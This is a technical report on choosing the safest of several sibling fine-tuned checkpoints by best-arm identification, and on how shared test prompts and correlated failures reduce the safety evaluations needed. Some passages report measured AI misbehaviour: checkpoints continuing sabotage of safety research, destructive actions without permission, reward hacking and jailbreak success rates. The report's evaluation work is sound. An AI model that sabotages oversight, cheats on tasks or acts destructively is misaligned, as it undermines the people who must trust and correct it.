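# Choosing the safest of several fine-tuned checkpoints: does correlation between them reduce the evaluations needed?

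## The problem of choosing the safest checkpoint

Developers of large language models first train a base model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on a much smaller set of examples or feedback, to teach it behaviors such as following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than the first stage, so a developer can do it many times with different data, settings or random seeds, or save the same run at several points. Each saved set of model weights is a checkpoint and a candidate for deployment. Checkpoints from the same base model are called siblings.

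Suppose a developer has several sibling checkpoints that are about equally useful and wants to deploy the least harmful one. Testing costs money, and the developer may choose wrongly after a limited number of tests. The statistical theory of such choices is called best-arm identification. Some recent methods in this field need fewer tests when the options are correlated, meaning that they tend to fail on the same test items. Sibling checkpoints seem well suited to these methods because they share nearly all of their training, but it is less clear whether the methods would save a developer much testing. No published study appears to have run such an algorithm on safety results from sibling checkpoints, so an answer has to come from theory, calculation, and measurements that researchers made for other reasons.

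Developers already compare siblings on safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners, includes results for several snapshots from the model's training. In one test, external testers placed two unreleased checkpoints partway through a task in which an AI research agent had already begun, in a small way, to compromise safety research. The earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%. In a separate test by Anthropic, which tempts the model to delete or disrupt things without permission, the final version took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, less often than an early version did. These comparisons look more like progress checks along one training run than attempts to choose between candidates, but they still give a rate of bad behaviour for each sibling on a common test.

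### What a test costs

*Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its abilities. Among other uses, such evaluations inform the decision whether a model is ready to deploy. In the simplest design, the developer draws a prompt from a test set, the checkpoint generates a response, and a judge (a person, or another model with a scoring guide) scores the response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. A pull is one evaluation of one checkpoint on one prompt. A checkpoint's harm rate is the probability that its response to a randomly drawn test prompt scores 1. This rate depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the checkpoint, so a different test set could produce a different ranking.

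A pull may cost very little when the prompt is a single question and the judge is a program, but it can cost much more when the model is an agent, working through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. One attempt at one task (a rollout) often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 rollouts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 per rollout. They add that a single benchmark can take weeks if the rollouts run one after another. Costs varied widely around that average, since the most expensive model in their study cost at least 150 times as much per token as the cheapest.

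Later papers also report high evaluation costs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 in fees for running one agent on eight benchmarks from that leaderboard. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites more than $2,200 for a single pass of the most expensive model over one software-engineering benchmark, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes. Agents also behave differently between runs, so one pass is often not enough.

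All of these are tests of ability, and safety tests can need more work per evaluation. When recognising the harm takes expertise, a person has to do the grading. Even automated tests can be large. In its behavioural audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran about 2,300 investigations for each model under study, most of them containing many separate conversations, and had two models score every investigation. A developer choosing among four or five checkpoints has to repeat all of this for each one.

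### The choice as best-arm identification

The theory takes its vocabulary from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, each with its own unknown average payout, and learns about a machine only by pulling its arm. In best-arm identification, the gambler wants to find the arm with the highest average payout in as few pulls as possible, regardless of winnings along the way. Here the arms are checkpoints. The developer wants the lowest harm rate rather than the highest average reward, but the two problems are equivalent if a harmless response scores 1 and a harmful one scores 0.

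*Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification* (Saad, Blanchard and Verzelen, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the task. Under fixed confidence, the developer sets an error probability δ in advance, say 5%, and keeps testing for as many pulls as it takes to identify the best checkpoint with probability at least 1 − δ. Under fixed budget, the developer sets the number of pulls in advance and accepts the resulting error probability.

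A developer with a deadline and a grading budget has a fixed-budget problem, but also wants to attach a stated confidence to the choice, as in the fixed-confidence setting. Doing both may be impossible, because the budget may run out before the evidence is good enough. Work on choosing between language models has mostly assumed a fixed budget. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) gives the learner a set number of model calls and maximises the probability of naming the best model. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) treats the choice of a software-engineering agent as a decision under a dollar budget. However, the theory in which a learner estimates the covariance between arms and uses it to stop sooner is written for fixed confidence, so it needs some adapting for a developer with a hard limit on pulls.

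Saad and colleagues also make two assumptions that matter for checkpoints. The first is that each prompt is a fresh random draw from the same source. Tolochinsky and colleagues instead treat the benchmark as a finite list, so testing every item settles the ranking on that list, at least if each model's score on each item is fixed. The random-draw assumption is a closer fit for a developer who cares about future users and not just the list. The second assumption is that there is exactly one best arm. If two checkpoints tie for safest, no amount of testing will separate them, and it makes more sense to look for a checkpoint within a set margin of the best.

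### How many pulls it takes

For independent arms, researchers understand the cost well. The gap between two checkpoints is the difference between their harm rates. Write Δᵢ for the gap between checkpoint i and the safest one, and σ² for the variance of a single outcome, a measure of how noisy one pull is. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of pulls needed is

log(1/δ) × Σ σ² / Δᵢ²

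where the logarithm is the natural one and the sum runs over every checkpoint except the safest. Saad and colleagues explain the sum in a helpful way. To show that one arm is the best is to show that each of the others is worse, so the total bill is the cost of all those comparisons added together.

The gap between two checkpoints' harm rates has the largest effect on how many pulls are needed to tell them apart, because the number of pulls grows with the inverse square of the gap. The random error of an estimated harm rate shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of pulls, and the developer needs that error to be small compared with the gap. If the noise stays the same, a gap half as wide therefore takes four times as many pulls, and a gap one tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many.

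Higher confidence requires comparatively few extra evaluations. Reducing the chance of error δ from 5% to 1% raises log(1/δ) from about 3.0 to 4.6, so the number of evaluations needed rises by roughly half.

Two hypothetical pairs of sibling checkpoints illustrate this. The common-harm pair has harm rates of 20% and 30%, and the rare-harm pair has rates of 1% and 2%. An outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). The numerator below is the sum of the two checkpoints' variances because both add noise to the comparison. This assumes that each checkpoint gets its own random prompts, so the outcomes are independent.

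| | Common-harm pair | Rare-harm pair |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rates | 20% and 30% | 1% and 2% |
| Sum of variances | 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37 | 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295 |
| Gap squared | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Variance divided by squared gap | 37 | 295 |
| Pulls per checkpoint at δ = 5% | about 110 | about 880 |
| Cost of both at $1.84 a pull | about $400 | about $3,250 |

The rare-harm pair needs eight times as many evaluations as the common-harm pair, even though its outcomes are far less noisy and one of its checkpoints is twice as harmful as the other. Its variance is about a thirteenth of the other pair's, but its squared gap is only a hundredth as large. Safety testing has this difficulty in general, because failures become rarer as models improve, and the differences between models get harder to detect.

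The formula omits constants, so the pull counts are only a guide. As a check, suppose the developer tests both checkpoints a set number of times and picks the one with fewer harmful responses. By the normal approximation, a 5% chance of a wrong pick requires about 100 pulls per checkpoint for the common-harm pair and 800 for the rare-harm pair, which is close to the table. The developer needs more pulls if the gap is not known beforehand and the procedure must be able to stop at any moment without breaking its guarantee. With 200 pulls per checkpoint, picking the one with fewer harmful responses is wrong about 1% of the time for the common-harm pair and about 20% of the time for the rare-harm pair, where the developer is comparing roughly two harmful responses with four.

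With more than two checkpoints, the one closest to the safest in harm rate adds the most to the number of evaluations needed. If a third checkpoint with a harm rate of 40% is added to the common-harm pair, its comparison with the safest contributes (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 = 10 to the sum, against 37 for the checkpoint at 30%. A clearly worse checkpoint takes few pulls to rule out, so a good procedure stops evaluating it early.

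The apparent size of any saving also depends on the variance assumed in the baseline. A 0-or-1 outcome has a variance of at most ¼, and a cautious developer might assume that maximum. For the rare-harm pair, this would inflate the estimate seventeenfold, to about 15,000 pulls per checkpoint, and almost any method would appear to save a lot by comparison. But algorithms that learn each arm's variance as they run have existed for years, as Saad and colleagues note. The fair baseline for judging the value of correlation is therefore the table above, which uses each checkpoint's true variance.

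### Why both pairs are realistic

Current models fail safety tests at very different rates. The security company Gray Swan publishes many such rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of the tracker's tests measures reward hacking, which is when an agent cheats to complete a task instead of doing it properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

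A model's scores also vary from test to test. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7% on Gray Swan's test of dark patterns. On chemical-weapons misuse, Gray Swan found that one attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards and a 2.3% chance of getting past Sol's, which is very close to the rare-harm pair. A developer could easily face both pairs of rates in the same week, with the same checkpoints.

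The reward-hacking rates of Astra and Sol are even harder to tell apart than those of the rare-harm pair. If we take the two rates as exact and treat every run as an independent pull, the gap is only 0.3 percentage points, and the formula gives more than 6,000 pulls per model at δ = 5%. For the two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints that continued sabotage in 12% and 7% of cases, it gives about 200. Gray Swan's models are finished products and not known to be siblings, so these figures don't show how far apart siblings usually are. If fine-tunes of one base model differ by less than separate products do, choosing between them will take even more pulls.

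The checkpoint selected as safest may still be too harmful to release. Certifying that its harm rate is below some threshold is a separate task that requires its own evaluations.

### When correlation would help

The calculations so far assume independent outcomes. The developer can instead test in rounds, giving the same prompt to every checkpoint not yet eliminated. The number of evaluations needed then depends on the variance of the difference between two checkpoints' outcomes on a prompt. This variance is lower when the checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts.

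Three conditions must hold for that to reduce the number of pulls. First, the outcomes must be correlated. Shared ancestry makes this plausible, but fine-tuning could change which prompts a checkpoint fails on as well as how many.

The correlation must also appear in single pulls, because the algorithm uses only judged responses. A prompt can be risky for both siblings but draw a harmful response from each only occasionally, at random. Their failure probabilities would then closely match, but they would rarely fail in the same round.

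Finally, close siblings take fewer evaluations to tell apart than unrelated checkpoints only if the gap between them shrinks less than the noise does. The number of evaluations needed depends on the square of the ratio of the standard deviation of the difference to the gap. If the standard deviation is half as large for close siblings, they need a quarter as many evaluations. But if the gap is also half as large, they need as many as two uncorrelated checkpoints that are twice as far apart. Testing that pair of siblings on shared prompts would still take a quarter as many evaluations as testing them on separate prompts.

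## How testing on the same prompts lowers the cost of a comparison

When two checkpoints answer different prompts, one of them may get an easier set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to students taking different exams. A student who scores 60% on last year's exam may not be stronger than one who scores 50% on this year's, because last year's exam may have been easier. The ten-point difference is better evidence that one student is stronger if both sit the same exam. Likewise, a difference in scores between two checkpoints is better evidence that one is safer if both answer the same prompts.

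### The variance of the difference

For a randomly chosen prompt, let X be the outcome for the more harmful of two checkpoints and Y the outcome for the safer one, each 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. The average of X − Y over all prompts is the gap between the two checkpoints' harm rates. The gap is hard to estimate because X − Y varies from prompt to prompt.

A variance is an average squared deviation from the mean. Let x and y be the deviations of X and Y from their own means, so that X − Y deviates from its mean by x − y. Squaring this gives x² + y² − 2xy, and averaging each term over prompts gives

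Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of xy and is positive when the two checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts. If each checkpoint gets its own prompts, the covariance is zero and only the sum of the two variances remains, as in the calculations for independent outcomes.

The average of X − Y over n independent prompts has variance Var(X − Y)/n, and its typical error is the square root of that. To tell the checkpoints apart, the developer needs this error to be at most some fraction k of the gap, with a smaller k for higher confidence. Solving for n gives

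n = Var(X − Y) / (k² × gap²)

The number of prompts needed is therefore proportional to the variance of the difference divided by the squared gap. At confidence 1 − δ, it is roughly log(1/δ) × Var(X − Y) / gap², again leaving out constants.

Engineers who compare simulated systems have used this identity for decades. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, study running two simulations on the same stream of random inputs. They point out that each system fixes its own variance, so the experimenter can change only the covariance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the identity to language models and calls the reduction in variance "free". The developer makes the same number of pulls whether or not the checkpoints share prompts.

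The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If both outcomes have the same variance σ², the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), and using shared prompts reduces the number of evaluations needed by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 halves the number, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked this formula on 40 comparisons between open models and found that it predicted the reductions closely.

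All of this assumes prompts are independent draws. Safety test sets often break that assumption, for instance by rewording one harmful request in twenty ways. The gap between two models may then come from a few groups of related prompts, and each group gives less information than the same number of independent prompts. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, on an exam with 14 subjects, the required number of questions was 432 by the simple formula and 13,621 after a correction for the grouping by subject. Testing both models on the same prompts does not remove this problem, because the differences between their results are still related within a group.

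### Which kind of similarity matters

Sibling checkpoints may fail on the same prompts, fail about equally often, or have similar weights. Only failing on the same prompts raises the covariance between their results.

Suppose two checkpoints each fail on 10% of prompts. The variance of the per-prompt difference between their results is zero if they fail on exactly the same prompts, and 0.20 if they never fail on the same prompt. Their average harm rates are the same in both cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that two average scores are not enough to recover the correlation, so the developer has to keep the result for every prompt.

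Two models with the same average score often fail on different questions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

Safety results show the same separation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 small models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Pretraining data explained about half of the variation in how often a model failed to refuse, though the margin of error was wide (12% to 70%). But the data had little effect on which prompts worked. Across prompts, failure rates had a correlation of 0.81 between models from separate pretraining runs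 on the same data, and 0.78 between models trained on different data. A developer could therefore change a model's average failure rate substantially without much changing which prompts it tends to fail on.

Weights are an even less direct guide to behaviour. Reordering a network's neurons changes its list of weights but none of its outputs. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, proposes a distance between models that ignores such changes, but it can still disagree with behaviour, since some models from the same lab behave alike although their weights show no common origin. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 models with very different parameters agreed on 99.2% of their predictions on average. Conversely, fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training while its weights still clearly show its ancestry.

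### Discordant prompts

On each prompt, both checkpoints respond harmfully, neither does, or only one does. In the last case, the prompt is called discordant. Let b be the probability that only the more harmful checkpoint responds harmfully, and c the probability that only the safer one does.

X − Y is then +1 with probability b, −1 with probability c, and 0 otherwise. Its average, the gap, is b − c. Its square is 1 on every discordant prompt and 0 on every other, so the average square is b + c. A variance equals the average square minus the squared average, which gives

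Var(X − Y) = b + c − (b − c)²

The table applies this to the common-harm pair under three patterns of overlap. The harm rates are 20% and 30% in every column, so the gap is always 10 percentage points.

| | No shared failures | Independent failures | All of the safer checkpoint's failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | 0% | 6% | 20% |
| Only the more harmful one fails (b) | 30% | 24% | 10% |
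| Only the safer one fails (c) | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Neither harmful | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| Variance of the difference | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Correlation | −0.33 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Prompts at δ = 5% | about 150 | about 110 | about 27 |

Prompts on which the checkpoints agree don't show which one is safer, so McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no data, uses only the cases where the two results differ. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes two methods that answered the same 200 questions and differed on 35 of them, split 18 to 17. With that much disagreement, 200 questions can reliably detect only a gap of about 8.3 percentage points or more. If the methods had differed on only 5 questions, the same formula would put the smallest reliably detectable gap at about 3 points.

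A higher correlation reduces the number of prompts needed only when the test prompts, and therefore the harm rates, stay the same. Suppose the developer doubles the test set by adding ordinary requests that neither checkpoint ever answers harmfully. If the common-harm pair's failures were independent before, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.14, because both checkpoints are now harmless on the same half of the prompts. But the number of prompts needed also rises, from about 110 to about 225, because that half can never show a difference between the checkpoints.

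Singh compared two compressed copies of the same model, made by different methods, on 1,000 school mathematics problems and averaged the results over five runs. One copy was right on 74.28% of problems and the other on 73.70%. Only the better copy was right on 9.12% of problems, and only the worse one on 8.54%. The variance of the difference is therefore about 0.177, against 0.385 if the outcomes were independent. This implies a correlation of 0.54, and testing both copies on the same problems reduces the evaluations needed for the same precision by a factor of about 2.2.

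That saving is typical. Wang found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference between two models' scores is close to the variance of one model's score, about half what it would be if their outcomes were independent. If the 0.58-point gap in Singh's example were exact, the developer would still need about 15,700 problems to confirm it at δ = 5%. The gap may not be real, because its sign changed with the random sample of text used during compression.

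### How high the correlation can be

Two checkpoints with different harm rates cannot have perfectly correlated yes/no outcomes, because perfect correlation would require them to fail on exactly the same prompts, which would make their harm rates equal.

Correlation is as high as possible when failures are nested, meaning that the more harmful checkpoint fails on every prompt the safer one fails on, and on some others. This happens, for example, if each prompt has a single difficulty score and each checkpoint fails on all prompts above its own threshold, with a higher threshold for the safer checkpoint. Glasserman and Yao describe the general result that generating both outcomes from one shared random number, so that they move in the same direction, gives the largest covariance that the two separate distributions allow.

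If p is the safer checkpoint's harm rate and q the other's, nested failures put the probability that both fail at p. The covariance is that probability minus pq, or p(1 − q). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the maximum correlation:

ρ_max = √( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

For the common-harm pair, the highest possible correlation is √(0.14 / 0.24), or about 0.76. For the rare-harm pair, with rates of 1% and 2%, it is √(0.0098 / 0.0198), or about 0.70. A measured correlation of 0.65 between checkpoints like these is therefore close to the maximum, although it might look moderate on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

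### How large the saving can be

The saving has a limit. Since c cannot be negative, b + c is at least b − c, which is the gap. The variance of the difference is therefore at least gap − gap², and it equals this minimum when failures are nested (c = 0).

For the common-harm pair, the variance falls from 0.37 to 0.09 at best, a factor of 4.1. For the rare-harm pair, it falls from 0.0295 to 0.0099, a factor of 3.0. At δ = 5%, the rare-harm pair would still need about 300 prompts, down from 880. At the earlier price of $1.84 a pull, that comparison would cost about $1,100 instead of $3,250.

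This floor exists because the developer learns which checkpoint is safer only from discordant prompts. When failures are nested, the proportion of prompts that are discordant equals the gap. For the rare-harm pair that is one in a hundred, so the developer has to test about a hundred prompts on average to see the first discordant one. The guarantee that Saad and colleagues prove for their sequential algorithm adds a further term of 1/gap to the number of evaluations.

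When harm is rare, the maximum saving depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two harm rates. Let the safer checkpoint's rate be p and the other's rp. If both rates are small, their squares are negligible, so the variance for independent outcomes is close to p + rp, or p(r + 1). The lowest possible variance is close to the gap, p(r − 1). Dividing one by the other gives a maximum saving of

(r + 1) / (r − 1)

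The prompt counts and correlations below assume that the safer checkpoint has a harm rate of 1%, with δ = 5%.

| Ratio of harm rates (r) | Maximum saving | Maximum correlation | Prompts if independent | Prompts at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11 times | 0.91 | about 16,300 | about 1,500 |
| 1.5 | 5 times | 0.81 | about 3,000 | about 600 |
| 2 | 3 times | 0.70 | about 880 | about 300 |
| 5 | 1.5 times | 0.44 | about 110 | about 70 |

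Correlation can help most when the checkpoints have similar harm rates, which is also when the comparison needs the most prompts. Even with the best possible overlap, comparing two checkpoints whose harm rates differ by a ratio of 1.2 takes more prompts than comparing two with a ratio of 2 and no correlation. When one checkpoint is five times as harmful as the other, the comparison needs few prompts to begin with, and testing both on the same prompts can reduce that number by at most a third.

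Real models span much of this range. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and found harm rates between 1.5% and 6.2%. Two Qwen models had rates of 1.5% and 3.1%, so the maximum saving is a factor of just under 3. For two Gemma models, with rates of 5.1% and 5.3%, the maximum is a factor of around 50 if we take the rounded rates as exact. The models in each pair differ in size, so they are not siblings, but siblings could easily have harm rates this close together.

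The study also gives a rough idea of how close real failures come to being nested. Mishra and colleagues counted 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, and 18 that drew one from all seven. These counts would have been about 370 and 90 if the failures had been perfectly nested, and about 1,370 and practically none if they had been independent. Some of this overlap is trivial, because nearly half of the prompts were ordinary requests. But suppose every harmful response came from a prompt labelled malicious, and we repeat the calculation on those prompts alone. Independent failures would still produce about 1,250 prompts with at least one failure. Failures therefore overlapped heavily, even across models from different companies, though few prompts drew a harmful response from every model.

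### When shared prompts do not help

Suppose two sibling checkpoints each fail on 10% of prompts but never on the same one. Their failures have a slightly negative correlation of −0.11, even though their average harm rates are equal and their weights may be nearly identical. Every failure falls on a discordant prompt, so 20% of prompts are discordant, and the failures continue to split evenly between the two checkpoints as the developer tests more prompts. The choice can still matter to users, since each checkpoint is harmful in situations where the other is not.

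If such siblings differ in harm rate, shared prompts make it harder to tell which is safer. Suppose one sibling had extra training to refuse hacking requests and the other to refuse requests about weapons. The first now fails only on weapons prompts, which are 30% of the test set, and the second only on hacking prompts, which are 20%. This case is the "no shared failures" column of the table for the common-harm pair. The variance of the difference is 0.49, so the developer needs about a third more prompts than if each checkpoint had its own random set. Glasserman and Yao show that, in general, common inputs help when both systems respond to them in the same direction. Here, changing a prompt from hacking to weapons makes the first checkpoint more likely to fail and the second less likely.

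Saad and colleagues note that even when the correlation is negative, the variance of the difference is never more than twice the sum of the two separate variances. Yes/no outcomes reach that limit only when, on every prompt, exactly one of the two checkpoints fails, so that their harm rates add up to 100%. When failures are rare, the variance stays far below the limit, because two checkpoints that seldom fail would hardly ever fail together even by chance, and removing those few shared failures changes very little. For the rare-harm pair, the lowest possible correlation is about −0.014, and the variance rises only from 0.0295 to 0.0299. Using shared prompts for that pair could cut the number of evaluations needed to a third, and at worst would raise it by a little over 1%.

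## An algorithm that learns the covariance as it tests

The savings calculated so far depend on the variance of the difference between two checkpoints, which a developer doesn't know before testing. A developer who guesses too low may stop early and choose the wrong checkpoint, and one who guesses too high runs unnecessary evaluations. Saad and colleagues address this with the Pairwise-BAI (best-arm identification) algorithm. It estimates the variance of every pairwise difference from the same results it uses to compare harm rates, so the developer doesn't need to know the correlations or the gaps between harm rates in advance.

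### The procedure

Restated for harm rates, each round works as follows:

1. Give a new random prompt to every checkpoint still under test, and score each response.
2. For every pair of checkpoints, update the difference between their observed harm rates and the observed variance of that difference from prompt to prompt.
3. Eliminate any checkpoint whose observed harm rate exceeds another's by more than a set margin.
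4. If only one checkpoint remains, stop and select it. Otherwise, start another round.

The margin in step 3 determines both the reliability and the cost of the algorithm. Let K be the number of checkpoints, t the number of rounds so far, ĥᵢ the observed harm rate of checkpoint i, and V̂ᵢⱼ the observed variance of the difference between i and j. The algorithm eliminates i if, for some other checkpoint j,

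ĥᵢ − ĥⱼ > (3/2) α √(2V̂ᵢⱼ) + 9α²

where α = √( log(1/δₜ) / (t − 1) ) and δₜ = δ / (2K² t(t + 1)).

This rule comes from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which bounds how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average, given the sample's variance. The term (3/2) α √(2V̂ᵢⱼ) allows for noise. It is small when two checkpoints fail on the same prompts, and it is the only part of the rule that depends on correlation.

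The term 9α² is a small-sample allowance that protects against an observed variance that is too low by chance. For example, two checkpoints with different harm rates may happen to agree on the first fifty prompts, so the observed variance is zero even though the true variance is not. This allowance shrinks faster than the noise allowance as testing continues, but correlation does not reduce it.

The algorithm uses δₜ because it compares every pair after every round, and each comparison could eliminate the safest checkpoint by mistake. It therefore gives each comparison a small share of the total error probability δ. The shares shrink quickly enough that their sum stays below δ however long the testing lasts. With two checkpoints and δ = 5%, the share at round 1,000 is about one in 160 million. This lets the developer look at the results after every prompt and stop as soon as the rule allows.

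The appendix gives an upper bound of 3δ, not δ, on the chance that any of the inequalities used in the proof fails. A cautious developer could therefore set δ to a third of the intended error probability. This would add about 5% to the number of rounds for the common-harm pair, since that number depends on δ only through a logarithm.

### The guaranteed number of pulls

Let Vᵢⱼ be the true variance of the difference between checkpoints i and j, and gapᵢⱼ the difference between their harm rates. Saad and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm selects the safest checkpoint and uses at most this many pulls:

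c × log(KΛ/δ) × Σᵢ minⱼ ( Vᵢⱼ / gapᵢⱼ² + 1 / gapᵢⱼ )

The sum runs over every checkpoint i except the safest. For each i, the minimum runs over every checkpoint j safer than i. Λ is the largest of these minimums, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the checkpoints.

The 1/gap term comes from the small-sample allowance, and it reduces the saving for yes/no outcomes. For the common-harm pair, with harm rates of 20% and 30%, the expression in brackets is 37 + 10 = 47 if failures are independent and 9 + 10 = 19 if they are nested. The guaranteed saving is therefore a factor of about 2.5, although the variance falls by a factor of 4.1. For the rare-harm pair, with rates of 1% and 2%, the expression falls from 395 to 199, a factor of 2, although the variance falls by a factor of 3.

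Saad and colleagues also give an example in which correlation removes the need for almost all the pulls. Two arms have normally distributed rewards, and the second arm's reward is always the first arm's plus a small, slightly variable amount. As this amount shrinks, the number of pulls needed to compare the arms grows without limit if they are sampled separately, but doesn't grow if they are sampled on the same draws. This can't happen with yes/no outcomes, because the variance of their difference is never much smaller than the gap between their means.

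The theorem describes how the number of pulls grows, but it is of little use for planning a budget. With the constants from the appendix, its upper bound for the common-harm pair is more than a million pulls, while the elimination rule would stop after several thousand.

### Eliminating a checkpoint without comparing it to the safest

The algorithm can eliminate a checkpoint by showing that at least one other checkpoint is safer. The other checkpoint doesn't have to be the safest, which is why the guarantee contains a minimum over j. If two mediocre checkpoints fail on nearly the same prompts, comparing them may eliminate the worse one long before a comparison with the safest checkpoint could.

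Suppose a developer has five sibling checkpoints. The safest has a harm rate of 20%, and its fine-tuning data differed from the others', so its failures are independent of theirs. The other four came from nearly identical runs and have nested failures, with harm rates of 21%, 21.5%, 22% and 22.5%. For each comparison, the table gives Vᵢⱼ/gapᵢⱼ² + 1/gapᵢⱼ, which is proportional to the number of evaluations the comparison needs.

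| Checkpoint to eliminate | Compared with the safest (20%) | Compared with the one at 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 3,360 | not possible |
| 21.5% | 1,530 | 400 |
| 22% | 880 | 200 |
| 22.5% | 575 | 130 |

Comparing every checkpoint with the safest takes about 6,340 evaluations in total. Using the comparison that needs the fewest evaluations for each checkpoint takes about 4,090, roughly a third fewer. Most of those 4,090 are needed to eliminate the checkpoint at 21%, which can only be done by comparing it with the safest.

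Saad and colleagues show that this effect can reduce the number of samples by up to a factor of K, the number of arms, when all the inferior arms have nearly the same average and are highly correlated, while the best arm is independent of them. The algorithm then needs many samples for only one comparison instead of K − 1. Such a large reduction is harder to reach with yes/no outcomes, because 1/gap grows as the harm rates of the inferior checkpoints get closer together. The effect also matters less if the safest checkpoint is strongly correlated with the others, since comparisons with it can then eliminate them using few samples.

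A checkpoint that would be useful for eliminating others may itself be eliminated early. The full version of Pairwise-BAI therefore keeps sending prompts to a checkpoint eliminated at round t until round 82t. That checkpoint can no longer be selected, but the algorithm can still use it to eliminate others.

An eliminated checkpoint eventually stops being useful for eliminating others. Suppose checkpoint B eliminates checkpoint C at round t, and C still hasn't eliminated a third checkpoint, D, by round 82t. Comparing C with B then took few evaluations, while comparing D with C takes many. The gap between D and B is the sum of the gaps from D to C and from C to B, and the standard deviation of the difference between D and B is at most the sum of the standard deviations for those two pairs. The ratio of standard deviation to gap for D and B therefore can't exceed the larger of the other two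 ratios. This means B can eliminate D with no more evaluations than C would need, so the algorithm can drop C.

The number 82 comes from the proof, where the upper and lower limits on when an elimination happens differ by a factor of 50. The rest of the 82 leaves room for a logarithm that grows with the number of rounds. Under the rule as written, a checkpoint eliminated at round 500 could stay under test until round 41,000. Saad and colleagues call the rule conservative. In their own simulations, they kept arms eliminated at round t only until round 2t, and found that even this took more pulls than dropping them immediately.

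If the developer drops eliminated checkpoints immediately, the algorithm still selects the safest one with probability at least 1 − δ. The proven limit on the number of pulls becomes weaker because it includes only comparisons with the safest checkpoint. This version seems better when each evaluation costs money.

Saad and colleagues also propose a variant that compares each arm with a weighted average of the others. This could help if no single sibling closely matches a checkpoint's failures but a mixture of several does. Its guarantee contains an extra factor of K, and they leave open how to search for the best weights.

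### How close this is to the best possible

Saad and colleagues prove a lower limit as well. For yes/no outcomes, they consider all sets of arms with given averages and given upper limits on the variance of each arm's difference from the best arm. Any algorithm with error probability δ must, for at least one such set, use on average at least this many pulls:

(1/8) × log(1/(4δ)) × Σᵢ max( Vᵢ / gapᵢ², 1 / gapᵢ )

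Here Vᵢ is the upper limit on the variance of the difference between arm i and the best arm, and gapᵢ is the gap between them. The larger of two positive numbers is at least half their sum, so this expression grows in the same way as the upper limit for the version that drops eliminated arms at once. If every arm is positively correlated with the best one, the expression and that upper limit match up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, so no algorithm can make much better use of the correlation as the gaps shrink.

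For the common-harm pair at δ = 5%, the formula gives a lower limit of about 7 pulls. "Nearly optimal" therefore describes how the number of pulls grows, not the constant factors, and leaves a lot of room for a more efficient algorithm.

The theorem assumes that every average lies between 25% and 75%, which excludes most safety tests. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because for positively correlated checkpoints the proof uses it only to keep the ratio of the two harm rates from becoming extreme. The argument still works for the rare-harm pair, where the ratio is two.

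The lower limit depends only on each arm's correlation with the best arm, so we can't tell from it whether Pairwise-BAI makes the best possible use of correlations among inferior arms, as in the example with five siblings. Saad and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a sharper limit for arbitrary covariance matrices, meaning any pattern of correlations among all the arms.

### Assuming the correlation instead of learning it

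An earlier method, from *Best-Arm Identification in Correlated Multi-Armed Bandits* (Gupta, Joshi and Yağan, 2021), requires the developer to have partial information about the correlation in advance. This is because the method follows the field's standard rules, under which the learner can't observe several arms on the same draw and so can't discover how their outcomes are related.

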